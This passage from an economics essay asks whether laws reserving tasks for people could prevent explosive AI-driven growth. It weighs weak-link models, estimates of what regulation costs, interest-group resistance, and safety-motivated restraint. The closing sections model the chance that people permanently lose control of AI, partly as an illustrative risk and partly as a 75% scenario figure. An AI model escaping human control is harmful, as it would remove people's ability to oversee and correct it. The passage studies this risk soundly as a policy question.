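The formula also describes a single economy with no trade. A country that reserved tasks for its own people could import goods made where AI did those tasks, though services such as haircuts and hip operations would be harder to import. The model also doesn't determine the value of f. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that they have no good information about what share of tasks AI would leave to people, and they see no reason within the model why it should be below 25%.

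### Weak links

Recent work on bottlenecks, which economists also call weak links, estimates how much growth a shortage of automation can remove. Jones and Tonetti asked what would have happened if, from 1950, American firms had been able to keep improving their machines but not to use them for any new tasks, which is almost exactly the effect of a strict law on use. They find that this would have eliminated at least 87% of the growth in productivity between 1950 and 2023 (here, growth in output beyond what extra labour and capital explain), or about 1.0 of 1.2 percentage points a year. In retail and software, a freeze from 1987 would have removed about half of productivity growth.

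The estimate is preliminary and depends on some bold measurement. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to identify which tasks firms had automated and when. The 87% falls to 57% if tasks substitute for one another even less well than they assume. If automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the estimated advantage of machines over people nearly vanishes, and so does the case for a large loss. Jones and Tonetti also assume that machines would have improved just as fast under the freeze, although companies would have had less reason to improve them.

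Computers provide some independent evidence for weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that an ordinary desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, while American growth stayed near 2%. Jones and Tonetti report that the share of business income going to computers and related technology has fallen since 2000, from about 4.3% to 3.0%. We would expect this if computing became abundant while other tasks remained scarce.

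Their forecasts vary enormously with how fast machines improve. If AI continues the pattern of the past, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains.

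Critics think Jones and Tonetti underestimate AI. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) puts growth in Jones's fastest scenario at 13% by 2040, but expects automation to come sooner and growth to reach at least 30% by then as a result. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* points out that Jones and Tonetti's model spreads new ideas evenly across all tasks, whereas companies would focus their research on whichever task was holding them up. The model also has no stock of digital workers that investment can expand.

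The point about research applies well to technical weak links but less well to legal ones. If robots can't wire an old house, a company can pay engineers to build a better robot. But if the law allows only licensed electricians to do the wiring, a better robot won't help until the law changes or someone finds a way to do without the electrician.

### Delay, a lower level and slower growth for good

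A restriction may postpone the gains from AI, reduce their final size, or permanently lower the growth rate. Suppose a ban stops all automation for ten years and then lapses, after which output rises 16-fold over the next ten. This ban only postpones the gains, and growth during the transition is still explosive, at 32% a year. But the delay is a large loss, because without the ban people would have been 16 times richer by the time it ended.

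A permanent rule can leave output lower than it would otherwise be. If people would have kept a tenth of the tasks anyway and the law makes them keep a quarter, output ends up 16 times its starting level instead of 100 times. Growth may still pass 30% a year on the way there, as in the ten-year example. Economists call the gain from partial automation a level effect, meaning a one-time rise in output, and it looks like explosive growth if it arrives quickly enough.

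A restriction can hold growth down permanently only if it reserves some essential tasks for people forever and people improve at them slowly. Jones and Tonetti consider a case where 5% of tasks always need people. On their figures, unlimited automation of the other 95% multiplies output by about 3.6. After that, growth falls to the rate at which people get better at the remaining work, which they set at half a percent a year. They have in mind technical limits, such as the difficulty of automating the running of a kindergarten classroom, but a law that permanently reserved the tasks for people would have the same effect.

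In the forecast based on past patterns, however, an economy in which people always keep 3% of the tasks is indistinguishable from a fully automating one for the next 75 years. A legislature that wanted to keep growth down in the 2040s would need to reserve far more tasks for people.

A small restriction may reduce growth most if it applies to research. Clancy described a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in which every invention requires a full set of tasks and innovation gets harder each year. If each task takes inventors 1% more hours every year, and machines take over 1% of the tasks every year, the two effects cancel out and growth stays at 2%. Growth becomes explosive only if automation speeds up greatly or becomes complete. A rule that slowed the automation of research to its old pace would therefore hold growth at its old rate, even if AI had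 made every other kind of work nearly free. Required clinical trials already have some of this effect in medicine, though no law covers research in general.

#### Whether the gains arrive in a burst

Besiroglu argued that bottlenecks are likely to delay explosive growth, but that severe ones could make it more likely. While a few tasks that are hard to automate hold back output, AI keeps improving at everything else. When someone automates those tasks, the accumulated productivity gains raise output in what he called "sudden spurts".

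The formula supports him, at least for laws that restrict use. Suppose that without any restriction AI would have taken over 90% of tasks in twenty years and raised output a hundredfold, which is 26% a year if growth is even. Now suppose a law reserves half the tasks for people for the first ten years and then expires. Output rises fourfold in the first decade, or 15% a year, and 25-fold in the second, or 38% a year. Output ends at the same level, but the temporary restriction has caused explosive growth that would not otherwise have happened.

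Jones and Tonetti's model leads to the same conclusion. When companies are free to choose, they switch a task from people to machines when the two cost the same, so output doesn't jump at the switch but grows afterwards as the machine improves. If a ban delays the switch, the machine may be a hundred times cheaper than the worker by the time the ban ends, and the economy then gets the benefit of years of improvement all at once.

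Whether this would happen depends on what companies did during the ban. If they had no prospect of selling an AI lawyer, they might never build one, so there would be little to release when the ban ended. They would also need enough chips to use it widely. There would be less to release after a ban on training than after a ban on use, because the better models would not yet exist, although hardware and methods could still improve.

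The speed at which the ban ended would matter too. If legislatures were as slow to revise old rules as Clancy expects, and took thirty years to remove a restriction, the 25-fold gain would average about 11% a year. Besiroglu is right that a restriction can produce a burst of growth, but his argument depends on governments lifting it fairly suddenly.

### Many small bottlenecks

Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks", of which regulation is only one kind, so his argument does not depend on a single law reserving a quarter of all tasks for people, which is unlikely. Robots may lag behind software. Some jobs leave no written record for an AI to learn from, so it might have to learn them as slowly as an apprentice does. Crops take a season to grow, audiences have limited time, and many people prefer a live concert or a human teacher. In advertising and patent disputes, better AI on both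 sides may only raise the cost of the contest.

He does not think that any one of these would prevent explosive growth by itself, but they matter in combination because different obstacles slow different industries. The industries without obstacles would not make up for the rest, because their products would become so cheap that these industries would shrink to a small part of the economy unless people bought vastly more from them.

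This makes the regulator's job easier than it looked above. Suppose that technical and social obstacles leave people with 20% of tasks. Output would rise 25-fold over ten years, or 38% a year. If the law reserved another 10% of all tasks for people, output would rise 11-fold, or 27% a year. The law would then prevent explosive growth, which it could not have done without the other obstacles. But it would have to reserve tasks that AI would otherwise have done. A ban on robot conductors, for example, would have little effect if nobody would have paid to see them.

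Besiroglu replied that companies could run a hundred experiments at once instead of one after another, design them better, and replace some with simulations. He argued that anyone who blamed a scarce material would have to show that it was vital and irreplaceable, and that even a huge effort could not expand the supply tenfold. He also stressed that automation would have to be very slow for growth to stay ordinary. If people keep a quarter of the tasks but AI takes a century to reach the others, the 16-fold gain comes to 2.8% a year, similar to the world's current growth.

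Clancy rightly considered many of these replies speculative. But his own list of obstacles has no numbers, so we can't tell from it whether they cover 5% of the economy or 50%. His best evidence is still that the past century of automation didn't bring faster growth. Besiroglu replied that AI would automate many tasks at once, but that argument depends on the speed of automation, which is what regulation is best placed to reduce.

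Samuel Hammond makes a different objection in his critique for the Foundation for American Innovation. He expects AI to bring a speed-up that "could be quite dramatic", but as a series of S-shaped curves, with each technology spreading quickly and then levelling off. He struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30%.

Part of his reasoning concerns demand. A pizzeria's costs per pizza may fall as it grows, but eventually people tire of pizza and want hamburgers, whose makers must start on their own cost curve. A rich man can own hundreds of cars but still has only 24 hours a day to drive them. Hammond also doubts that human work must be essential for people to spend money on it. Machines can already pour coffee, but baristas in rich cities still earn good wages because people there can afford to be served by a person. On this view, f never falls very far, because people keep choosing human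 work when they no longer need it.

He argues that for growth to break through existing legal obstacles, someone must override property rights on a massive scale and replace much of the present system of government. People who expect incentives to sweep regulation aside are therefore implicitly forecasting a change of regime. He compares growth at such rates to a car that accelerates from 60 to 600 miles an hour in four seconds.

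The argument shifts some of the burden of proof to those who expect rapid growth, because property law, planning procedures and courts already exist, and a country would have to dismantle parts of them for factories to double every two or three years. It is less convincing as a prediction that these obstacles will remain. Governments have suspended ordinary procedures in wartime, and a place with few landowners, or a government that could ignore them, might not need to dismantle much.

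### What ordinary regulation has cost

Dawson and Seater (2013), in *Federal regulation and aggregate economic growth*, estimated how much growth past regulation has removed from the American economy. They measured regulation by the number of pages in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of federal rules, which grew from 19,335 pages in 1949 to 134,261 in 2005. They fitted an equation relating output to current and past page counts and to tax rates, then used it to estimate how output would have developed if the code had stayed at its 1949 length. They estimated that growth would have been about two percentage points a year higher, enough to make the economy roughly three times as large after 56 years.

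The estimate has varied a good deal. *Federal Regulation and Aggregate Economic Growth* (Dawson and Seater 2008), an early draft of the same article, put the lost growth at only one point. *Regulation and Productivity Growth* (Dawson 2020) reports that adding eleven years of data, up to 2016, lowers the published figure to 1.4 points and halves the estimated effect on productivity.

Overfitting is one reason for caution. Dawson acknowledges that the original method could estimate as many as 46 parameters, and its best equation for productivity used 23, fitted to 57 annual observations. An equation that flexible can fit random variation in the data. The revised equation uses 15 parameters. Page counts are also a crude measure of how much rules restrict. Dawson and Seater ask how one should measure the regulation contained in "Thou shalt not pollute", a rule that takes up one line but could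 close a factory.

Coffey, McLaughlin and Peretto (2020) measured regulation by industry. They used RegData, a database that searches the text of federal regulations for binding words such as "shall" and "must" and estimates which industries each rule affects. This let them compare 22 industries from 1977 to 2012, whereas Dawson and Seater had only one national series. According to a summary by the think tank Bruegel, they found that the build-up of rules slowed American growth by an average of 0.8 percentage points a year after 1980, and that the economy would otherwise have been about 25% larger in 2012. The US Council of Economic Advisers had already used the 0.8 figure, from a 2016 version of the study, as the headline figure in its case for deregulation, according to Econbrowser's *A Curiously Non-Quantitative Assessment of Deregulation Effects on Economic Growth*.

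Other evidence is mixed. In *Regulation and Economic Growth*, Coffey and McLaughlin studied British Columbia, where a new government began cutting rules in 2001. They associate a cut of about 36% with growth about one percentage point higher. But Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2017), in *Is Regulation to Blame for the Decline in American Entrepreneurship*, also used RegData and found that rising federal regulation could not explain the long decline in American business dynamism. If rules were holding back growth, one would expect them to discourage new firms. Bruegel's review also reports an estimate that a ten-point regulatory reform changes output per head by between −1.4% and 3.5%, a range that includes zero.

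None of these studies can easily establish cause, because governments don't regulate industries at random. They may regulate an industry because it is already in trouble, which would exaggerate how much regulation slows growth, or because its growth has created new dangers, which would hide the slowdown. The figures also leave out benefits that aren't part of measured output, such as cleaner air.

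Even if the estimates are taken at face value, they are tiny compared with the growth that an AI restriction would have to remove. Cutting growth from 30% to 3% would remove 27 percentage points, about 34 times the 0.8 points that Coffey, McLaughlin and Peretto found. If the British Columbia result were extrapolated absurdly far beyond its range, removing 27 points would take more than ten times the present stock of rules. Keeping growth below the 30% threshold, rather than returning it to 3%, could take much less.

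Comparing the effects in percentage points is somewhat unfair, because a rule can only remove growth that would otherwise have happened. American growth averaged a little under 3% a year from 1980 to 2012, so the 0.8 points lost to added rules were roughly a fifth of what growth would have been without them. Cutting 30% growth by a fifth would still leave about 24%. Bringing it down to 3% would take a cut of nine-tenths, close to what Jones and Tonetti estimate for a complete freeze on new automation and far larger than any effect found for ordinary regulation.

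Past estimates may still understate what existing rules would cost in an economy with capable AI, because a rule can become more costly even if the regulatory code gets no longer. A law that only doctors may prescribe medicine costs little when only doctors know what to prescribe. If AI could prescribe as well as a doctor for a few cents, the same law would keep a large amount of cheap care off the market.

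## Who wants restraint, who opposes it and who prevails

The better AI gets at prescribing medicine, the more doctors gain from a law that reserves prescribing for them. The argument that AI is too valuable to restrain is based only on what patients lose under such a law. In principle, patients could pay doctors to accept repeal and still come out ahead, so such a wasteful law should not last. Economists have three main explanations for why societies have often blocked profitable technologies anyway.

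### Why societies block profitable technology

People who have spent years learning an old technology may vote to keep out a new one. *Choosing Not To Grow* (Krusell and Rios-Rull, 1992) models an economy in which everyone lives for three periods. Someone who works with one technology for two periods becomes a manager in the third, and managers earn more when more young people work under them. A new technology draws young people away, so managers and the middle-aged people training to become managers vote to tax it so heavily that nobody adopts it. The young want the new technology because it raises their lifetime income. Older people without special skills also tend to want it, since young people learning it don't compete with them for ordinary work.

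Majority voting can produce either lasting growth or lasting stagnation, depending on how many people start with a stake in the old technology. The published version, *Vested Interests in a Positive Theory of Stagnation and Growth* (Krusell and Ríos-Rull, 1996), instead finds a long cycle in which successful innovators gain enough influence to ban the next technology, and innovation resumes only as they leave the economy.

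On this theory, a 40-year-old radiologist should resist AI much harder than a medical student who can still choose another career. The resistance should fade as radiologists retire, perhaps over 25 years, unless hospitals keep training new ones. But in the model, young people favour progress because the new technology also needs workers and managers. If AI left them nothing worth learning, they might vote to restrain it too.

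In the model in *Monopoly Rights* (Prescott and Parente, 1997), one group in each industry has the exclusive right to supply labour to firms that use a particular production process, and it uses that right to keep inferior methods in place. Earlier studies had estimated that monopoly reduced output by a few per cent at most, but Prescott and Parente find that ending this arrangement could roughly triple output with no extra inputs. Paying the group its entire former income would then take no more than half of the gain. For AI, the nearest equivalent to these groups is the licensed professions, whose legal rights matter more than the number of people in them.

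*Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) argues that a group strong enough to block a technology should also be strong enough to allow it and take a share of the proceeds. British landowners supported industrialisation even though it reduced the value of their land, because they kept their political power. Acemoglu and Robinson therefore expect resistance mainly from people who would lose political power. Nobody can credibly promise to compensate them, because they couldn't enforce the promise once they were out of power.

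"Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective" models a ruler who can adopt or block a new technology. The technology raises output, which makes him more popular and gives him more to tax, but it also unsettles the country or enriches his rivals, which makes him easier to replace. Rulers who face strong competition adopt it because citizens would otherwise replace them, and very secure rulers adopt it because they have little to fear. Rulers in between block it, such as those of Austria-Hungary, who suspected that railways would bring revolution. A foreign threat makes blocking less likely, because a backward country is easier to invade.

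Applied to AI, the theories give different predictions:

| Source of resistance | Who would resist AI | When compensation would work | When resistance would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing skills | Mid-career specialists | If they trusted later governments to keep paying | When they retire and nobody replaces them |
| Monopoly rights | Licensed professions, strong unions | If the state bought out their rights in advance | If customers could get the service elsewhere |
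| Fear of losing power | Governments that are fairly secure but could fall | Hardly ever | If falling behind a foreign rival became more dangerous |

AI would make it easier for governments to afford compensation but harder to promise it credibly. If output rose a hundredfold, a government could easily afford to pay every displaced lawyer a fortune. But the payments would have to continue for decades, and Krusell and Rios-Rull point to governments' limited ability to commit to such transfers. Lawyers who doubted that the payments would continue would therefore do better to keep the ban.

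### The case that AI is too valuable to restrain

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) argues that Western governments will not deliberately slow AI, partly because of rivalry with China. It notes that AI has obvious military uses and that the bloc with the best technology has usually won such contests. This agrees with Acemoglu and Robinson's result on foreign threats.

His other reason is public finance. Productivity growth has slowed, birth rates are too low to replace the working population, and voters won't accept mass immigration or the end of the welfare state. The US Treasury puts the federal government's unfunded commitments at $79.5 trillion over 75 years, with 95% of the shortfall in Social Security and Medicare. Carvalho expects governments to see AI as the solution and to exempt it from rules on land use, energy, copyright and data protection. But paying for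 pensions probably doesn't require close to 30% growth, so a finance minister might fight a rule that cut growth from 4% to 2% but tolerate one that cut it from 30% to 10%.

Governments also have a more immediate reason to protect AI, because building it accounts for a large share of current American growth. Economists calculate this share from the national accounts by dividing the increase in spending on building AI by the total increase in GDP. Careful economists first subtract the increase in related imports, because GDP is consumption, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $60 million on imported chips, investment rises by $100 million and imports by $60 million, so GDP rises by only $40 million.

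No official category covers AI, so each economist chooses which purchases to count. Gizmodo collected several widely differing estimates for 2025, and Fortune (2026) quoted one from another economist. For 2026, Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports a calculation by economists at the Federal Reserve Board, and the Dutch bank ING offers three estimates of its own.

| Period | Estimate from | Share of US growth | What it counts |
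|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | Jason Furman, in Gizmodo | 92% | Information-processing equipment and software |
| First three quarters of 2025 | Economist in Fortune | 12% | AI-related sectors |
| Third quarter of 2025 | St. Louis Fed, in Gizmodo | 39% | AI-related investment |
| All of 2025 | Goldman Sachs, in Gizmodo | "Basically zero" | AI investment |
| First quarter of 2026 | Federal Reserve Board economists, in Axios | 35% | Software, data centres, power and computing equipment, after imports |
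| Second quarter of 2026 | ING, broad | 50% | All information-processing equipment, software and data-centre construction |
| Second quarter of 2026 | ING, narrow | 44% | Computing equipment and software |
| Second quarter of 2026 | ING, narrow, after imports | 36% | The same, minus net imports of computers and chips |

The best estimates for 2026 are the two that subtract imports, and in both, AI spending accounts for about a third of growth. Federal Reserve Board economists find that it contributed 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1% annualised growth.

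AI accounts for a third of growth partly because everything else is growing so slowly. If the economy had grown at 4%, the same 0.73 points would have been 18% of growth. Without AI, some of the money, builders and electricity would have gone to other projects. Furman's later estimate, that data-centre construction had raised output by about 0.3%, is probably a better guide to how much output would be lost at first if building stopped.

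The contribution to growth also depends on rising spending. The investment firm Apollo, cited by Fortune, expected the largest cloud companies to invest $646 billion in 2026, about 2% of American GDP. If they spent the same share every year, the money would keep thousands of builders and suppliers in work but would no longer push growth above its usual rate. Goldman Sachs expects the boost to peak in late 2026 or early 2027 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*).

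Rising share prices may widen the group of people who would lose from restrictions on AI. Goldman estimates that gains in AI-related shares led Americans to spend an extra 0.25% of GDP over the past year, so a restriction that frightened investors would also hurt people who have never used a chatbot. This wider interest in share prices protects training and data-centre construction better than it protects the use of AI in a particular job. A ban on AI lawyers, for example, would not stop a half-built data centre unless investors took it as a sign of further bans.

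### Thin gains and concentrated losses

Who fights for a technology depends on how much each person stands to gain or lose, not just on the technology's total value. Suppose a licensing rule costs each of 100 million households $50 a year and raises the annual income of each of 100,000 professionals by $50,000. Households lose $5 billion a year and the professionals gain the same amount, but each professional has a thousand times as much at stake as each household. The professionals will pay for lobbyists and attend hearings, while most households will never hear of the rule.

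Much more capable AI would change these numbers. If the same rule cost each household $5,000 a year, candidates could win elections by opposing it. The argument from value is therefore strongest for expensive services that people buy often, such as medical care, and weakest for the thousands of smaller restrictions that few voters notice.

People also have little reason to defend AI if the gains go to somebody else. Lichtenberg reports a finding by Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, that revenue per worker and profit margins are rising at the seven largest American technology companies but flat at the other 493 companies in the S&P 500. Some costs, however, already reach everyone. Carollo and colleagues find that the AI boom has raised the prices of memory chips, other data-centre parts and software enough to increase headline inflation.

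Jacobs and Zamparelli (2025), in *Towards a Political Economy of Automation*, show how the distribution of wealth could affect voting on automation. Automation helps people who own capital and hurts people who depend on wages. When wealth is more concentrated than labour, the typical voter depends mostly on wages, so a democracy chooses less automation than would maximise output. If votes were proportional to wealth, the country might choose too much. Greater concentration of wealth makes both results more extreme. If AI produced enormous gains for a few owners, support for restraint could therefore grow along with those gains.

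#### Parliaments and the public

Parliaments so far show little sign of such a turn. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected about 1.5 million speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used a language model to find 5,317 speeches about AI and work and to classify what each speaker proposed. Of the proposals, 55.2% were to support or invest in AI, 21.8% to regulate or restrict it, 20.6% to train workers and 2.3% to compensate them. The regulation category includes mild measures, such as limits on monitoring employees, so the 21.8% overstates support for rules that would noticeably reduce growth.

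The figure for compensation is the most surprising, because compensating those who lose out is the obvious way to overcome resistance. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that there may not yet be enough of them to organise. The main conflict is over whether to speed AI up or hold it back. The radical left mostly wants regulation, and describes AI as a threat in about nine out of ten of its speeches that take a clear view. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill to halt the building of new AI data centres nationwide. Greens are evenly split between regulation and support, while social democrats lean towards support.

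Conservative, liberal and Christian-democratic parties mostly speak of AI as an opportunity. So does the radical right, even though workers whose jobs are exposed to automation are more likely to vote for radical-right parties. If those parties decided that their voters had more to fear from AI than from falling behind other countries, restraint could gain support quickly. Winning office might moderate a party's views, however, since governing parties speak more favourably of AI than opposition parties do, even after allowing for ideology. AI still takes up less than 1% of parliamentary speech, which means few parties have positions that would be hard to change.

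Ideology seems to matter less among the public. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a statistical analysis of 14,239 responses, found that attitudes varied strongly with income and with how risky people thought AI was, but only weakly with left-right ideology. Occupation made no clear difference. This counts somewhat against the theory of vested skills, although the occupational categories are broad enough to group lawyers with managers who may want to replace them with AI.

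Many people may not yet see themselves as potential losers from AI. In a 2023 Pew survey cited by Carvalho, 62% of respondents expected AI to have a major impact on the workforce within twenty years, but only 28% expected an impact on their own job. The two figures would probably be closer if respondents were answering from experience instead of guessing, and opposition to AI would then be easier to organise.

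#### Professions, unions and money

Organised groups have already won some protection. An Illinois law reserves therapy for people, which protects therapists whether or not legislators intended it to. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts ratified a contract in February 2025 that raised wages by 62% over six years and kept a ban on fully automated terminals. The union was strong enough to win the raise without giving up the ban.

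AI companies and their investors have far more money than most of their opponents. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million to help candidates who favour light regulation. But the industry is divided. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards, and the largest developers endorsed a slower pace that September.

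For now, supporters of AI are winning the general argument, while well-organised groups are winning exceptions for themselves. A few exceptions would have little effect on growth, since the law would have to reserve about a quarter of all tasks for humans to keep growth below 30% a year during a ten-year transition. But their effect could increase over time. Clancy and Besiroglu discuss an economy in which AI makes most things cheap, so the industries that interest groups protect best take up a larger share of spending. Those groups would then hold back more of the economy even if they won no new laws.

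### Could AI weaken the people who want to restrain it?

Besiroglu argued that AI could remove this opposition by making workers less powerful. Strikes are effective because employers need the strikers, so they would be less effective if AI could do the same work for less. Governments could also use AI to suppress protests, and companies could put data centres far from cities, where crowds would find them hard to sabotage. The people who profited from AI would then have much more influence over the rules. Besiroglu called this prospect "very unfortunate" but thought it made lasting restraint less likely.

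*Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) models a similar possibility. In the model, companies decide how many tasks to automate, and workers decide whether to join a revolt that would permanently take the owners' capital if it succeeded. Automation shifts income from wages to capital, which makes a revolt more tempting. Each company ignores its small effect on that risk, so companies together automate more than is safe for owners as a class. A government that served only the owners would therefore restrict automation, at least while it had no other way to prevent a revolt.

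But the government in the model can also pay workers not to revolt or repress them by force. The more tasks companies automate, the more the government has to pay workers, whereas repression costs a fixed share of output. As capital accumulates, repression becomes cheaper than paying workers, unless repression is very expensive or the threat of revolt is very weak. Owners then want even more automation than the market would bring, since lower wages leave more for them. In a version of the model that starts with a democracy, owners eventually support a coup.

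The result supports Besiroglu, though owners may favour restraint while workers are still dangerous and abandon it once they have the means of repression. How closely this resembles a real country depends on whether the owners control the government there, as the main model assumes.

Clancy's reply, that such arguments already assume very powerful AI, also applies here. If AI is less powerful than Besiroglu expects, employers will still need workers, who will still be able to vote and strike. His prediction becomes much more plausible if AI is powerful enough to make most workers unnecessary.

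Clancy's reply is stronger because workers lose their bargaining power only after AI has replaced a large share of them. A restriction that keeps them in their jobs therefore also preserves the power they need to defend it. Besiroglu's mechanism can't easily remove a restriction that is working, but it could remove one that is failing. For example, if a country protected its lawyers and doctors but let AI replace everyone else, those two professions would have few allies. The weakest restrictions would then fail first, and their failure would make the others harder to defend.

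### Growth that fails for lack of rules

Carvalho also expects AI to end owners' dependence on workers, but he draws nearly the opposite conclusion about growth. He warns that without suitable measures, AI may not produce a growth take-off, and GDP could even shrink. He presents this as a tail risk worth guarding against and accepts that AI might instead bring abundance.

He also argues that AI would discourage people from learning. A student who hears that AI outperforms 85% of competitive programmers has less reason to learn to program. The decline in learning could spread, because skills in one field help people acquire skills in others, and people learn from colleagues, neighbours and role models. Employers would respond by automating more, which would discourage later students further. Owners who no longer needed educated workers would also have less reason to pay for public schools.

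Losing human skills would reduce output only if some tasks still needed people. If AI did every job well, the loss would be sad but would do little economic harm. If some tasks still needed people, growth would eventually depend on how fast people improved at them, and according to Carvalho they might be getting worse. Carvalho's argument therefore works best in the partly automated economy that Clancy expects, although he spends most of his essay imagining AI that can replace nearly everyone.

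In his other scenario, GDP falls largely because of how it is measured. Rich families might own robots that grow their food, make their clothes and clean their houses, and so have little need to buy or sell. Official output could then fall even as these families lived better, because GDP leaves out most of the services that households provide for themselves. Everyone else would really be poorer, because they would have lost both their customers and the taxes that paid for public services.

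Carvalho thinks slowing AI would be unwise and nearly impossible. He proposes antitrust policy to limit economic power, choosing some legislators by lot, and AI systems owned by democratic countries other than the United States. Antitrust action would restrain the largest developers in a narrow sense, but its purpose would be to spread the gains widely enough for schools, markets and elections to survive. If he is right, some rules that cost AI companies money could make explosive growth more likely.

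## Restraint for the sake of safety and its cost in growth

Doctors and dockworkers want to restrain AI to protect their incomes. Many AI researchers and the heads of some AI companies want to slow it because they fear that people will lose control of it, which might kill everyone. Most of them do not oppose growth. How much growth they would prevent depends on how much danger they are willing to accept for the sake of growth and how long it takes to make AI safe.

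### How much risk is growth worth?

Charles Jones, the economist who studies weak links, set out the basic trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, society chooses T, the number of years for which it uses AI. Each year of use raises consumption by g, which he sets at 10%, and carries a chance δ (delta) of 1% that AI kills everyone. After T years society stops, and both the growth and the danger end. It chooses T to make the following as large as possible:

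e^(−δT) × u(c₀ × e^(gT))

The first factor is the chance of surviving all T years. The second, u, is the wellbeing a person gets from a year of life. It depends on consumption, which starts at c₀ and grows at rate g.

The decision to use AI for another year depends on whether 10% more consumption is worth a 1% chance of death. Americans' willingness to pay to avoid fatal risks implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% risk of death is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so AI is worth using. If the risk were 2% a year, the equivalent loss would be 12% and society should never start.

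The balance shifts as people get richer. A second car adds less to life than the first did, while staying alive becomes more valuable. Once a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, the 1% risk cancels the 10% gain, and society should stop.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists measure this with a number called γ (gamma), and they use values including 1, 2 and 3. When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls to half its previous level if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2, and an eighth if γ is 3.

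| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption at the end (today = 1) | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2% |

The answer depends on γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If γ is 1, society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. It should stop using AI after only four and a half years if γ is 2, when people are just 57% richer.

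With γ at 1, wellbeing has no upper limit, so infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain death. With γ at 2 or 3, wellbeing approaches a ceiling not far above its present level. On the same figures, people should then accept a one-off risk of at most 14% (γ = 2) or 8% (γ = 3), even in exchange for unlimited consumption.

Jones finds that even cautious people would accept much larger risks from AI if it also cured diseases and lengthened lives than if it only raised consumption. With cures, they would be weighing the risk that AI kills them against a lower risk of dying from disease, so it would matter less that extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

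The model undermines the argument that AI is too valuable to restrain, because the value of further growth falls as people get richer while the value of survival rises. But it assumes a single decision-maker, so it leaves out the possibility that others will continue developing AI if one party stops. It also measures the value of survival by what living people would pay for their own, which gives no separate weight to future generations. Counting them would lower the acceptable risk.

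The 1% and 10% figures are illustrations, not estimates. In *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese translation of his survey article, Jones (2026) calls catastrophic risk the more speculative danger but says it deserves to be taken seriously. He also discloses that he has worked for Anthropic since 30 June 2026.

### Going slowly in order to learn

Jones assumes that society knows how dangerous AI is, whereas Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assume in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) that it doesn't. Each industry in their model can keep an old technology or adopt a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology might cause a disaster, after which some of the industries that adopted it could not switch back. Every year without a disaster makes it more likely that the technology is safe.

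In this model, it is best to adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster as confidence grows. If the damage would be large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because a more powerful technology does more harm when it goes wrong. Companies adopt too quickly because other people bear part of the harm. Applying the same restriction to every industry helps, but it is generally not the best policy.

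The result depends on people learning about the danger as time passes. If the dangers of AI show up only in use, people learn nothing by waiting. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. In its model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology that may be good or bad for society, and it can never scale back down. People learn both from using the technology more and from waiting, but more use is risky and waiting delays the benefits. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, and either cares less than the regulator about the harm or gains more from success.

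The regulator could tax the technology, cap its final scale, or limit how far the company may go in each period. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the per-period limit gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the company knows or wants. The regulator sets the limit at the level it would choose if it ran the company itself, and changes it as news comes in. If the company goes slower than the limit allows, the regulator has no reason to object, because a company that takes danger less seriously than society does must have a good reason to wait.

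They also prove that, if there are only finitely many levels of technology, the regulator might later want to abandon any other policy with the same guarantee, so companies may not believe that the regulator will stick to it.

Neither paper argues for holding growth to its ordinary rate. Good news about the technology would lift the speed limit in one and speed up adoption in the other, so the restraint only postpones growth unless the technology turns out to be bad. The theorems don't determine how strict the limit should be, because that depends on what the regulator believes about the danger. Both papers also leave out foreign rivals that the regulator can't control.

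### Buying time for safety research

Waiting can reduce a danger as well as reveal it if researchers use the time to work on safety. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator can promise to keep both the risk low and the delay short. His model covers the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually every mental task. In the model, a company divides its growing stock of compute among serving customers, developing stronger models, and researching safety. What it learns about safety lowers the danger from all its later models.

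The scenario's numbers are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed forecasts about AI. At full speed the period lasts 18 months, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. The regulator caps the risk at close to 1% a month and lets each stage of development arrive up to 12 months late, which is about how long a rival would need to catch up.

The two promises conflict because safety research takes time:

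1. Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows.
2. The company must therefore halve the danger almost six times.
3. With all its compute on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17 months.
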